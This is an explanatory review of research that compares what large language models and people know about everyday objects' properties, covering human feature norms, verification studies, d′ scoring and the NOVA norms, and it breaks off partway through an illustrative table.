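# What large language models know about the properties of everyday objects, and where their judgments differ from people's

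## How psychologists record what people know about objects

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. They learn a good deal about everyday objects, such as that dogs have tails and cellos have strings. To compare this knowledge with people's, researchers need a record of what people know. Psychologists have been compiling one since the 1970s, when Eleanor Rosch began asking volunteers to describe ordinary things. They call the resulting tables feature norms.

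In this work, a concept is the kind of thing a noun names, such as dog or beer bottle. A property, or feature, is anything that can be true or false of a concept, such as "has wheels" or "can breathe". Feature norms are tables with a row for each concept, a column for each property, and a mark wherever people said the concept had that property. Concepts that share many marks, such as lion and tiger, count as similar. Psychologists use these tables to study how people sort things into categories, and what patients lose when brain damage takes away their knowledge of some kinds of object.

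### From answers to a table

Ken McRae and colleagues published the best-known norms in 2005. About 725 people described 541 living and nonliving things, and the researchers condensed their answers into some 2,500 features. Simon De Deyne and colleagues published the Leuven norms, which cover animals and artefacts in Dutch, in 2008. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013), from Cambridge, covers 638 concepts.

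Researchers compiling norms first choose which concepts to include, and that choice affects the results. The only flower in the McRae norms was the dandelion, so "is a flower" seemed to be a property unique to dandelions. Devereux and colleagues corrected this by adding buttercups, daisies, sunflowers and pansies.

Next, people list the properties of a concept from memory. McRae's volunteers had a form with ten blank lines for each concept. In Cambridge, 30 people saw each word on a screen and listed at least five properties for it, each time picking an opening from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of") and completing it.

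People word the same thought in many ways, so the compilers have to merge the wordings. Different people wrote "made of cloth", "made of fabric" and "made of material", and Devereux and colleagues treated these as one feature. They also split compound answers, so anyone who wrote "has a long neck" was also counted as having written "has a neck".

These decisions can determine whether a property gets into the norms. McRae and colleagues kept a feature only if at least 5 of 30 people had produced it, whereas the Cambridge cutoff was 2. In a sample of partly processed answers for "turtle" that Devereux and colleagues print, 23 people mentioned a shell, 3 mentioned a beak, and one said that turtles are cold-blooded. Four wrote "has a tail" and a fifth wrote "has a little tail". The tail meets McRae's cutoff only if that last answer is split in two, which brings the count for "has a tail" to five.

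A few projects add a verification step, in which people judge whether a given property is true of a given concept. Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers (2023), in *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5*, describe how this worked in Leuven, where 1,003 people listed ten features for each of six to ten words. Four raters then judged every animal feature for every animal, and every artefact feature for every artefact. Verification is laborious because the number of questions is the number of concepts times the number of features. A table the size of McRae's would need almost 1.4 million questions, each answered by several raters.

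### What people leave out of a list

Verification is worth the effort because the lists people write leave out much of what they know. The standard example comes from *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to help build a set of norms called NOVA. Most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans, but for little else. When asked directly, most also agree that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have long necks.

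*Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language* (2024) reproduces the McRae entry for duck with fifteen features. The features include that ducks waddle, quack, migrate, have webbed feet, live in ponds and are hunted by people. The entry doesn't mention a duck's neck or eyes.

A latent property is one that people accept when asked about it but rarely list. Some latent properties are odd resemblances, like the neck of a cello. Others are very general. Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers point out that tigers have DNA and can breathe, but people seldom say so when describing a tiger. Tigers share these properties with a great many other living things, so a table that omits them makes distant kinds look less related than people think they are.

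One likely reason people leave so much out is that they take the task as a request for whatever sets a thing apart, and breathing does not set a tiger apart from other animals. Another is that some attributes are hard to describe, and *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) describes norms as biased towards those that are easy to put into words. Many people can recognise an animal by its gait, for example, but would struggle to describe the gait on one line of a form.

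In *Sensorimotor dominance in semantic feature listings* (2025), Pattullo, Matić Škorić and colleagues proposed that people picture an object and list what they see, which would explain why they list "tail" for "dog" but not "has molecules". They tested this on 4,436 cue words and some 69,000 listed features, using ratings of how concrete each word is. The results give the proposal modest support. More concrete cues tended to have more concrete features (a correlation of 0.83), but a uniform pull towards the senses would have produced concrete features for abstract cues too. They base their case for an additional bias towards the senses on the intercept of a regression, which they read as the value for a wholly abstract cue. But they had centred the predictor on its mean, so the intercept describes an average cue and the argument fails as stated.

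An empty cell in a table made from lists may mean that the property is false of the concept, or that it is true but too obvious to mention or awkward to phrase. Anyone who scores a language model against the lists alone will therefore mark some correct answers as mistakes. Verified norms also have gaps. The Leuven raters never judged animal features for artefacts or artefact features for animals, so the norms don't record whether a tiger has wheels or a pillow has fur.

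### Fact, consensus and typicality

Deciding what counts as a correct answer is also difficult, because a model's judgment can agree with the facts, with what people say, or with what is normal for that kind of object, and these sometimes differ.

In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on statements including "Rabbits are hind gut fermenters." A biologist could confirm that this is true, but most people have never considered it. A model that accepts the statement is factually correct, but its answer doesn't show whether it shares ordinary human knowledge.

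Human consensus is the answer that all or most of the people asked would give. For "is cute", said of a dog, there is nothing else to go by, and Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues told their raters to judge such properties by common consensus. How much agreement counts as consensus is up to the researcher, and it matters. Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers treated a property as true only if all four Leuven raters had accepted it. One dissenter was enough to turn a "yes" into a "no", and by this rule a dog cannot become dirty. (Raters do dissent: in the later NOVA study people gave conflicting answers for about 40% of the pairs.)

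Typicality concerns what is normal for a kind. People accept that all normal cars have four wheels, for example, even though three-wheeled cars exist. The NOVA raters, however, were told to accept anything that is sometimes true, such as "is brown" for a dog, although a normal dog doesn't have to be brown. In the experiments in *Principled connections guide semantic feature production*, people readily accepted sentences of the form "all normal Xs have Y" for the features that volunteers list first and most often, which suggests that people tend to list features they consider normal for the kind.

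A model that answers "false" to "brown" for a dog may still know what colours dogs come in. It may have answered whether dogs are normally brown, when the researcher meant to ask whether some dogs are.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Once a researcher has settled which pairs of concept and property are true, scoring is a matter of counting. When the model accepts a true pair, that is a hit; when it rejects one, a miss. Accepting a false pair is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. Two rates follow:

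hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

Neither rate means much alone. A model that answers "true" to everything has a perfect hit rate. Psychologists therefore combine the two in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which they borrowed from the theory of signal detection:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. If a model accepts false pairs as often as true ones, the two terms cancel and d′ is 0. d′ increases as the model gets better at distinguishing true pairs from false ones.

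A model that accepts 95% of true pairs and 5% of false ones would have a d′ of 1.645 + 1.645, or about 3.29. A second model that accepts 99% of true pairs and 15% of false ones would have a d′ of 2.326 + 1.036, or about 3.36. The second model scores slightly higher despite making three times as many false alarms. The bell curve thins out at its ends, so raising hits from 95% to 99% adds 0.68 to d′, while raising false alarms from 5% to 15% subtracts only 0.61.

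In practice the difference can be large, because most pairs of a random concept and a random property are false. If 1,000 of 10,000 pairs were true, the first model would accept 950 true pairs and 450 false ones, so about a third of the properties it assigned would be wrong. The second would accept 990 true pairs and 1,350 false ones, so more than half would be wrong. Anyone studying the false properties that models give to objects therefore needs the two rates behind d′ as well as d′ itself.

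### Two ways to read a model's judgment

Researchers can check whether a person thinks an object has a property by asking and recording the answer, but with a language model they can use either its written reply or the probabilities behind it. Given some text, a model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

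A researcher can ask a language model a question ("Is the property 'has a long neck' true of a duck?") and read its answer. Or the researcher can give the model a sentence and combine the probabilities of its tokens into a probability for the whole sentence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) used pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". If the model gives the first sentence the higher probability, it has in some sense learned what archers do.

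A model's written answers and its probabilities often disagree. Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families and found that probabilities generally did as well as written answers or better. They concluded that a wrong written answer cannot prove a model lacks the knowledge, since the model must also understand the question and report on itself. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked at 21 open models and warned against equating a model's answers with what its probabilities show. However, both studies dealt largely with grammar and word prediction, which are quite different from judgments about the properties of objects.

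In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell plausible events from implausible ones. They used three small models of the time, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with and without extra training to follow instructions. The models gave the plausible sentence a higher probability in 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the type of sentence. When asked for written answers about pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the instruction-trained Mistral model scored 84% with one wording of the question and 50%, which is chance, with another. Falcon and MPT stayed at chance whatever the wording.

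Probabilities are an imperfect measure of knowledge too. As Kauf and colleagues note, a sentence can score low because it is long or its words are rare, so researchers compare sentences that differ by one word or that use the same words in a different order. Reporting bias is harder to remove, because writers, like volunteers listing properties, mention what is new or unusual and skip what everyone knows. "Dogs have livers" might get a low probability because people rarely write it.

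Probabilities don't always give better results than written answers. On the nanny-and-boy pairs, Kauf and colleagues got 73% from the instruction-trained Mistral model's probabilities and 84% from its written answers to the better-worded question. Researchers often have to rely on written answers anyway, because companies that sell access to their models can withhold the probabilities. OpenAI removed access to some of one model's probabilities two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted.

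## Asking models to list an object's features

The most direct way to compare a language model with McRae's volunteers is to give it the same task. In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) did this with the davinci version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They used a model because each set of human norms covers only a few hundred concepts, while GPT-3 could list features for all 1,854 objects in THINGS, a database of object names and photographs.

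The original GPT-3 continued text instead of answering questions, so Hansen and Hebart included example answers in each prompt. The prompt began with three questions of the form "What are the properties of a chair?", each followed by that object's entry from the McRae norms (it is furniture, it is made of wood). It then asked about a new object, and GPT-3 
supplied the answer. The researchers went through all the objects 30 times, with different examples each time, to imitate pooling answers from many people.

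A program then cleaned up GPT-3's answers, a job that compilers of human norms do by hand. It split answers at the commas, removed tautologies such as "a rose is a rose", merged synonyms, and broke "it is a big tree" into "it is a tree" and "it is big". It also deleted words like "usually", so "it is usually brown" would have become "it is brown". Fewer than 1% of the features contained such a word.

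### More features, similar patterns

GPT-3 produced about 102 features per object. Hansen and Hebart kept only those that appeared in at least four of the 30 runs, which left 67. Norms collected from people have fewer: the McRae norms have 13 per concept with a cutoff of five, and the Cambridge norms have 36 with a cutoff of two. Cutoffs can't explain the whole difference, because the Cambridge norms have fewer features than GPT-3's list despite a lower cutoff.

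The researchers also sorted samples of features by type. Encyclopedic facts were the most common type in both people's lists and GPT-3's, and perceptual features were less common. GPT-3 gave more functions (what a thing is for) than the Cambridge volunteers did, but it differed less from McRae's volunteers, whose answers it had been given as examples. Hansen and Hebart acknowledge that GPT-3 may have been copying the way people list features, in which case the mix of types is weak evidence of what it knows.

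They also tested whether the lists could predict how similar people find two objects. They turned each list into a row of numbers, one per feature, counting the people or model runs that listed it. They computed the cosine similarity of each pair of rows, which is 0 when two objects share no features and 1 when their features occur in the same proportions. They then correlated these similarities with people's ratings and judgments.

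| | McRae norms | Cambridge norms | GPT-3 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per concept | 13 | 36 | 67 |
| Correlation with relatedness ratings (55 word pairs) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with similarity ratings (26 word pairs) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with similarity judgments (317 objects) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The first two comparisons use very few word pairs, but the third uses many more, and there GPT-3 did as well as the Cambridge volunteers. The two sets of lists also accounted for much the same part of people's judgments. GPT-3's lists separated categories such as birds, fruits and vehicles at least as clearly as the human lists did, except for clothing. Finer groupings differed a little. Among 45 land animals, GPT-3's lists grouped the farm animals together, while the Cambridge lists grouped the dangerous ones together.

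None of this shows that the individual features were true, because one false feature out of 67 barely changes an object's similarity to other objects. Hansen and Hebart saw no obvious errors among the most frequent features of a few example objects, but they did not report an error rate for the 124,569 entries in the final table.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to list the features of 30 reptiles, amphibians and tools, without giving it examples from human norms. Errors were easy to find in its lists. For example, GPT-3 listed "have wings" as a feature of an anvil.

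Other entries in the same lists were correct but would be unfamiliar to most people. For example, GPT-3 wrote that boa pythons "are dimorphic", meaning that males and females differ in form. A psychologist studying how people think about snakes would have to remove this entry. Such entries probably account for some of the length of GPT-3's lists, but neither study measured how much.

The nearest thing to an error rate comes from a slightly different task, naming kinds of an object instead of its features. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers and eight open models from 2023 and 2024 to name kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses. They counted a model's answer as valid if the phrase appeared at least once in a huge collection of Italian web text. Llama 3.1 70B gave valid answers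 82% of the time, compared with 53% for Mistral 7B. The average across models was 85% for foods and 52% for plants.

Many of the rejected phrases followed the pattern of a real one. Llama 3.1 70B produced the five-armed candelabrum, which exists, and then candelabra with other numbers of arms, up to thirteen. It also listed cross-stitch knitwear, although cross-stitch is an embroidery stitch, not a knitting stitch.

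The test is rough and errs in both directions. Pedrotti and colleagues give a "red California fir" and a geranium with oak leaves as examples of invention, but the California red fir is a real tree and gardeners do grow an oak-leaved geranium. A wrong answer can also pass the test. For example, models gave *piede di porco*, the Italian for a crowbar (literally "pig's foot"), as a kind of foot.

Even the models' valid answers were rarely the ones that came most readily to people. The best model on this measure, Mistral's NeMo 12B, had 24% of its top five answers in common with the human top five. The overlap was larger for dogs, and the answers that differed were still reasonable. NeMo listed the beagle and the Siberian husky where people listed the dachshund and the chihuahua. Models sometimes gave many more valid answers than people did. Llama 3.1 70B named 26 real kinds of orchid, while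 the Italian volunteers named five.

### Sharing the work between people and a model

Combining human lists with a model's makes sense if the human lists are accurate but expensive and the model's are cheap but unreliable. *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing* (Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers, 2023) proposed a way to do this. The researchers had found that GPT-3 would answer that alligators are not green and that they can be used to suck up dust. They reasoned that people's feature tables contain enough regularity to catch answers like these.

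Certain features tend to occur together. Animals with feathers usually have beaks and lay eggs, for example, so a much smaller number of underlying patterns can summarize a table of several hundred features. Mukherjee and colleagues extracted ten such patterns from the Leuven norms using singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra. To fill in a new concept, they asked Google's Flan-T5 XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters, whether each feature was true of it. They then found the mixture of the ten patterns that best fitted all the answers and read the concept's features off that mixture. If Flan-T5 wrongly gave a lizard feathers but got most of its other features right, the best-fitting mixture would be that of a reptile, so the final list would leave out feathers.

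The researchers tested the method by removing one concept at a time from the Leuven norms and trying to reconstruct it. The method scored higher than Flan-T5's raw answers on d′, which combines hits and false alarms, for both animals and tools. The improvement was much clearer for animals, partly because Flan-T5 already did well on tools. It persisted when the researchers withheld as much as 70% of the human data, so a fairly small set of human norms may be enough to correct a model's answers about many other concepts.

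Most of the corrections removed features, because Flan-T5 had labelled far too many as true. Some of those labels may have been reasonable, since Mukherjee and colleagues counted a feature as true only if all four Leuven raters had accepted it. The correction method can only assign features that are already in the human table. It also pulls every concept towards the usual pattern, which is unhelpful for real exceptions, such as a bird that cannot fly.

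### What comes up when a model writes freely

Models newer than GPT-3 and Flan-T5 make fewer crude mistakes, but they still differ from people in what they mention. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) repeated two human listing experiments with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiments used abstract concepts such as justice, so the main results are only indirect evidence about everyday objects.

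In the first experiment, each model gave four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four types: sensory and bodily experience, social situations, emotions and inner states, and verbal associations. The researchers then checked whether each model used each type for the same words as people did. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97 on this measure. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.38, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.30. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The second experiment used different words and a different set of types, and the best score was similar, at about 0.37.

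The same models did far better when asked to rate words on named dimensions. They rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on how strongly each related to colour, emotion, morality and eleven other dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with an estimated human limit of 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human limit when rating and 32% when listing.

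The human limits are hard to reach because they come from comparing the average of one panel of people with the average of another. A single person would fall short of them too. But collecting more answers from a model hardly helps. When the researchers ran the small model Gemma 3 4B 100 times instead of 10, its score in the listing task rose only from 0.31 to 0.32.

The second experiment also had a control set of 119 concrete words, which come closest to everyday objects. The models scored between 0.36 and 0.53 on these words, compared with a human limit of 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. That seems too strong, since even the best model got little more than halfway to the human limit on concrete words. The scores also reflect only which types of property a model mentions, and a list can have an unusual mix of types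 without containing anything false.

The study does suggest that we can't infer much from the features that a model, like a person, leaves off its list. The GPT-3 lists that Suresh and colleagues collected also suggest this. Together they contained 580 different features for 30 concepts, which makes 17,400 possible pairs, and GPT-3 had listed only 786 of them. When the researchers asked GPT-3 a yes/no question about every pair, it answered yes for 7,845.

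This tenfold increase can't all be latent knowledge, because many of the new entries must have been false. GPT-3 accepted 45% of all the pairs, but something like half of the pairs must have matched a tool with a reptile's feature or a reptile with a tool's. For all the accepted pairs to be true, nearly every reptile feature would have to be true of nearly every reptile, and likewise for tools. Despite these errors, the completed table resembled people's more closely than the original lists did.

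### Whether a model's answers agree with each other

Suresh and colleagues were after a different question, which was whether a model has one settled picture of how objects relate or gives a different picture each time someone changes the task. People's pictures are fairly stable. The researchers showed this by estimating the similarities among the same 30 concepts in three ways:

- from the Leuven feature tables, which Belgian students had produced in Dutch, counting a feature as true if at least one of the four raters had accepted it;
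- from a triplet task, in which 18 Americans judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third;
- from direct ratings, in which 10 Americans scored all 435 pairs of concepts from 1 to 7.

Each method yields a map in which similar concepts lie close together. To compare two maps, the researchers rotated and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured how much one map accounted for the variation in the other's distances. For people, the maps from features and triplets agreed at 96%, those from features and ratings at 84%, and those from triplets and ratings at 72%, despite differences in language, country and decade.

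GPT-3's features and triplets agreed at 72%, about as well as people's two least consistent methods. Its similarity ratings agreed with either of the others at less than 50%, and they also matched people's judgments poorly. The map from GPT-3's ratings accounted for only 14% of the variation in the human triplet map, while the map from its completed feature table accounted for 89% of the variation in the human feature map.

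The choice of concepts makes all these percentages hard to interpret. Half the items were reptiles or amphibians and half were tools, so any two methods that separate those groups will agree quite well. Many of the triplets were also close to meaningless, such as whether a caiman or a tortoise is more like an anvil. Some models failed in ways that look more like trouble with the question than odd judgments about the objects. Flan-T5 XXL chose the alligator when asked whether an alligator or a spanner is more like a shovel. Flan-UL2, another Google model, answered "Dangerous" when it had to choose between a caiman and a crocodile.

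A much larger study supports the idea that a model's ability to handle the question matters. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave the triplet task to 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They collected 35,000 judgments from each model on 128 varied objects from THINGS, including a lion, a banjo and a car. They then compared the resulting maps with one built from 4.7 million judgments by more than 12,000 people.

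Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. Larger models also had more human-like maps, with a correlation of 0.45, but size didn't improve the prediction once the researchers controlled for other characteristics, such as instruction tuning and the width of the models' internal layers. Training on images didn't help. GPT-5.4, which the researchers added for comparison, ranked below some open models with much lower scores on standard benchmarks. fastText, a far simpler and smaller system that stores one fixed list of numbers per word, did notably well.

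Instruction tuning may help because it changes how a model organises objects, or only because it helps the model give a sensible answer to a question about them. Studdiford and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe the tuning as bringing a model's representations closer to people's. Their measurements can't separate the two, because they built every map from written answers. The study is also correlational and used only one kind of task. It shows that models have become better at triplets, but not whether a recent model's triplets, ratings and features agree with one another. Suresh and colleagues tested that agreement only in models from 2023 or earlier.

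Studying a model's internals avoids the problem of written answers but brings others. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, in more than 40 models. For human data, it used ratings from the 1970s of how typical 1,049 items are of 34 categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. When a program grouped the embeddings into clusters, the clusters matched human categories well above chance in every model.

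The models' embeddings captured typicality much less well than category boundaries. If they reflected typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, distances correlated with people's typicality ratings at less than 0.2. The highest correlations, up to about 0.4, came from older and smaller systems such as BERT and word2vec. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of categories but miss their internal structure.

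The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The typicality figures come mainly from the embeddings at a model's input, before any processing, and later processing could identify robins as typical birds. When Heyman and Heyman (2024) asked ChatGPT for typicality ratings, the agreement with people was between 0.60 and 0.64, according to Pedrotti and colleagues. Pedrotti and colleagues tested whether models give a higher probability to "X is a type of dog" when X is a breed that comes readily to mind. Across all their objects, Llama 3.1 70B gave the higher probability to the more readily named kind in 70% of pairs where people's preference was strong and 59% where it was weak, with chance at 50%.

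Language models can contradict themselves about what is not true of an object. *Say What You Mean! Large Language Models Speak Too Positively about Negative Commonsense Knowledge* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested models of the time on negative facts, such as that lions don't live in the ocean. In one task the model had to write a sentence containing certain keywords, and in the other it answered a yes/no question about the same fact. Models often wrote a false sentence even though they answered the question correctly. For example, a model might write "Lions live in the ocean" but answer "No" when asked whether they do.

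Reporting bias is a likely explanation. People rarely write that lions don't live in the ocean, so a model asked to put "lion", "live" and "ocean" into one sentence has seen few examples of the negative form and many sentences about where animals do live. Listing features is closer to the keyword task than to the yes/no question, because the model is producing statements that are nearly all positive. So a model may list a false property that it would reject if asked about it directly.

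## Asking models whether a feature is true of an object

Verification is the most direct way to find out whether a model knows an object's latent properties, because the researcher supplies the property instead of relying on the model to mention it. A program can also put hundreds of thousands of questions to a model, far more than any panel of volunteers would answer.

### Flan-T5 and the Leuven norms

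In 2023, Suresh and colleagues asked Flan-T5 XXL whether each of 2,026 features was true of each of 129 animals and 166 artefacts from the Leuven norms, for a total of 597,670 questions. These included the pairs that the Leuven raters had skipped, which matched animals with artefact features or artefacts with animal features. Every prompt gave two solved examples (a book is not female, but it can be digital) and asked for a one-word answer, true or false.

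Scored by the strict rule that all four raters had to agree, Flan-T5 did as follows:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 76% | 10% | 2.11 |
| Animals | 70% | 19% | 1.48 |
| Artefacts | 77% | 11% | 2.10 |

Flan-T5 missed about a quarter of the properties that people had agreed on, and it did better on artefacts than on animals. The published d′ values are about 0.1 higher than the rounded hit and false-alarm rates imply, but the pattern is still clear.

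Flan-T5 got some obvious facts wrong, answering that a horse doesn't have eyes. The twenty animal features on which it most often answered "false" when the raters answered "true" include "has eyes", "has legs" and "is an animal", which people know but don't bother to write down. Flan-T5 also did badly on which animals live in Belgium and what two local hardware chains sell, but those errors have more to do with where the norms come from. Suresh and colleagues also count Flan-T5's answer that a rooster doesn't lay eggs as an error, though it is correct.

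Flan-T5 was also right in many of the cases counted as false alarms. The human norms list "not eaten" as false of a car, so the model was marked wrong for saying it was true. The features it most often accepted for artefacts against the norms include "does not lay eggs", "is not a pet" and "doesn't have 1000 paws", all of which are true of a hammer. The raters had skipped pairs like these, and the scoring treated each blank as a "no". The real false-alarm rate was probably lower than 10%, though we can't tell from the study by how much.

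The scores also depended on how many raters had to agree that a feature was true. For animals, Flan-T5 accepted 48% of the true pairs when one rater's "yes" was enough, and 70% when all four raters had to agree. So the more people accepted a property, the more likely Flan-T5 was to accept it. Its false-alarm rate also rose, from 13% to 19%, because the stricter rule counted pairs with one, two or three "yes" votes as false.

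Suresh and colleagues then used triplets to test which table better matched people's similarity judgments. The Leuven table and Flan-T5's table predicted people's choices equally well when one option was much closer to the target than the other. The Leuven table did better when both options were close to the target, and Flan-T5's did better when both were distant. Missing ratings explain part of Flan-T5's advantage with distant options. When the target was an animal and both options were artefacts, the Leuven table contained almost no information for choosing between them, because raters had not judged animals on artefact features or artefacts on animal features. But Flan-T5's table also did better when all three were animals and both options came from a different category than the target, and raters had judged every animal feature for those triplets. This is decent evidence that the model's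 extra "true" answers included real shared properties that the human table lacked.

### Building NOVA

The same group later built a much larger table, NOVA, which it presented in 2025. Suresh and colleagues published the final version in *Topics in Cognitive Science* in April 2026. They wanted people to supply the features and models to verify them, so that the table would contain only properties that people think of but would record everything those properties apply to.

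The 786 concepts include the 565 object names in Ecoset, a large set of photographs of common things, and the concepts in the McRae and Leuven norms. They also include some general words, such as "animal" and "vehicle", and some familiar specific ones, such as "robin" and "trout".

Fifty online workers then saw up to 75 words each and typed as many features as came to mind for each word. This produced at most 3,750 lists, or fewer than five per concept, compared with the 30 per concept that McRae's team had collected.

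The workers produced about 25,000 different features. To merge those that differed only in wording, Suresh and colleagues had GPT-3 convert each phrase into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and combined the phrases whose numbers were nearly the same. "Has a furry outer layer", "is furry" and "feels furry" became one feature, while "is hairy" stayed separate. About 20,000 features remained, and the researchers kept a random sample of about 8,200. Matching each of these with each of the 786 concepts gives 6,436,554 pairs.

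Paying people to judge all six million pairs of objects and features was impractical, so the researchers paid 556 online workers to judge 10,545 randomly chosen pairs and used the answers to choose a model for the rest. A worker might see "alligator" paired with "has legs", which is reasonable, "has wheels", which is absurd, or "has ears", which is hard to judge. At least five workers judged each pair, and they could skip any that made no sense. Everyone who answered agreed on 6,122 pairs, which became the answer key.

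For each of the same pairs, the researchers asked eight models whether the property was true of the concept and requested a one-word answer, "True" or "False". One version of the prompt contained only this request, and another also included two solved examples, one true and one false. A program searched the first five tokens of each reply for "true" or "yes" and for "false" or "no". In the rare cases where it found none of these words, it recorded "false".

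GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did best of the single models when its prompt included the two examples. Flan-T5 XXL with the same two examples came second. It beat GPT-4o prompted without examples, as well as six newer open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters: three from Meta's Llama 3 series, Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma 2 and Ai2's Olmo 2. However, Flan-T5 answered "true" too readily, which raised both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate.

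To reduce false alarms, Suresh and colleagues had GPT-4o check every "true" answer from an open model, and accepted an object-feature pair only if both models agreed. This check can only remove features, so it also loses some correct ones. It works best if the two models make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepted one false pair in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one false pair in a hundred. In practice, models learn from much the same text and probably share many mistakes. The check still raised every open model's score above GPT-4o's own.

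For the full table, the researchers chose Flan-T5 with a GPT-4o recheck. Flan-T5 judged every pair that the workers had not listed and answered "true" for 534,010, about 8% of the total. GPT-4o rechecked only these pairs, which kept the cost down. If Flan-T5 still rejected the pair linking horses with having eyes, the recheck could not correct that error.

### How hard the test was

The combination reached a d′ above 3 on the unanimous pairs. That is a high score, but the test was easier than the task the models were then used for. The researchers had removed the roughly 40% of pairs on which people disagreed, and the full table contains millions of such pairs. Removing them was reasonable because no answer to a contested pair is clearly wrong. However, the score may not reflect how well the models judge less clear-cut questions, such as whether an alligator has ears rather than whether it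 has wheels.

(Some of the disagreement was probably carelessness. The workers had three or four seconds per judgment, and if each of five people slipped on one answer in ten, about 41% of pairs would draw at least one stray vote.)

The test may have been unfair to the models because it left out an instruction the workers received, which was to accept any feature that is sometimes true. A model that judged whether a feature is usually true could therefore lose marks.

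Because the workers used a generous rule, if the models did follow people's answers, a mark in NOVA's table shows that an object can have a property. It doesn't show that the object usually has it, or that anyone would think of the property as belonging to that kind of thing.

### Counting the new features

A concept has about 700 features in NOVA, compared with about 20 in the table built only from what the workers listed. The average feature applies to about 67 concepts, up from two, and features that belong to a single concept fell from 78% of all features to 5%. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people's knowledge of features may be "considerably richer" than earlier norms had suggested, though they allow that some of the increase may come from false positives.

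The number of features should surely increase, given how much people leave out of their lists, but the size of the increase is less certain. This is partly because the starting number was so low. With fewer than five lists per concept, many features that a sixth or tenth person would have mentioned were missing. Similar features were also only lightly merged, so a rabbit that is both furry and hairy gets two features for what most people would call one fact, and 700 features represent fewer than 700 separate pieces of knowledge.

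The fall in the share of unique features from 78% to 5% is weaker evidence of latent knowledge than it looks, because a feature stayed unique only if the models rejected it for all 785 other concepts. If they wrongly accepted one concept-feature pair in 280 at random, a feature would have about a 6% chance of staying unique, and the share would fall from 78% to 5% without any latent knowledge. Real false alarms would cluster on vague features, so it would take more of them to produce the same fall, but a low error rate could still account for much of it.

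Oddly, GPT-4o also seems to have rejected almost none of the pairs it checked, though the paper doesn't give the number. Flan-T5 gave 534,010 "true" answers, or about 680 per concept. Adding the 20 or so features that people had listed for each concept makes 700, and the researchers report "about 700" for the finished table. Even if that meant 650, GPT-4o would have rejected only 7% of the pairs.

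This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that rechecking improved Flan-T5's score, since the improvement depended on GPT-4o catching false alarms. One of the published figures may belong to a different stage of the work. For example, the results would be consistent if 534,010 were the number of pairs left after the recheck. If it is the number of pairs that were rechecked, then NOVA is nearly identical to Flan-T5's table and still contains most of the false alarms that the recheck was supposed to remove.

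### How many of them could be false

Even when d′ is above 3, many of the properties a model assigns can be false, because true pairs are rare. Suppose again that a model has 95% hits, 5% false alarms and a d′ of 3.29, and that it judges 1,000,000 pairs, of which 5% are true. It would accept 47,500 of the 50,000 true pairs and 47,500 of the 950,000 false ones, so half of the properties it assigned would be false.

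This invented model would give each concept about 780 of NOVA's features, so its table would be about as dense as NOVA. That doesn't mean half of NOVA is false, because the same d′ can come from very different pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, which produce very different tables. The rows below, also illustrative, each have a d′ of 3 and would produce 700 features per concept.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of all pairs that would have to be true | Share of accepted pairs that would be false |
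|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 6.7% | 2% | 76% |
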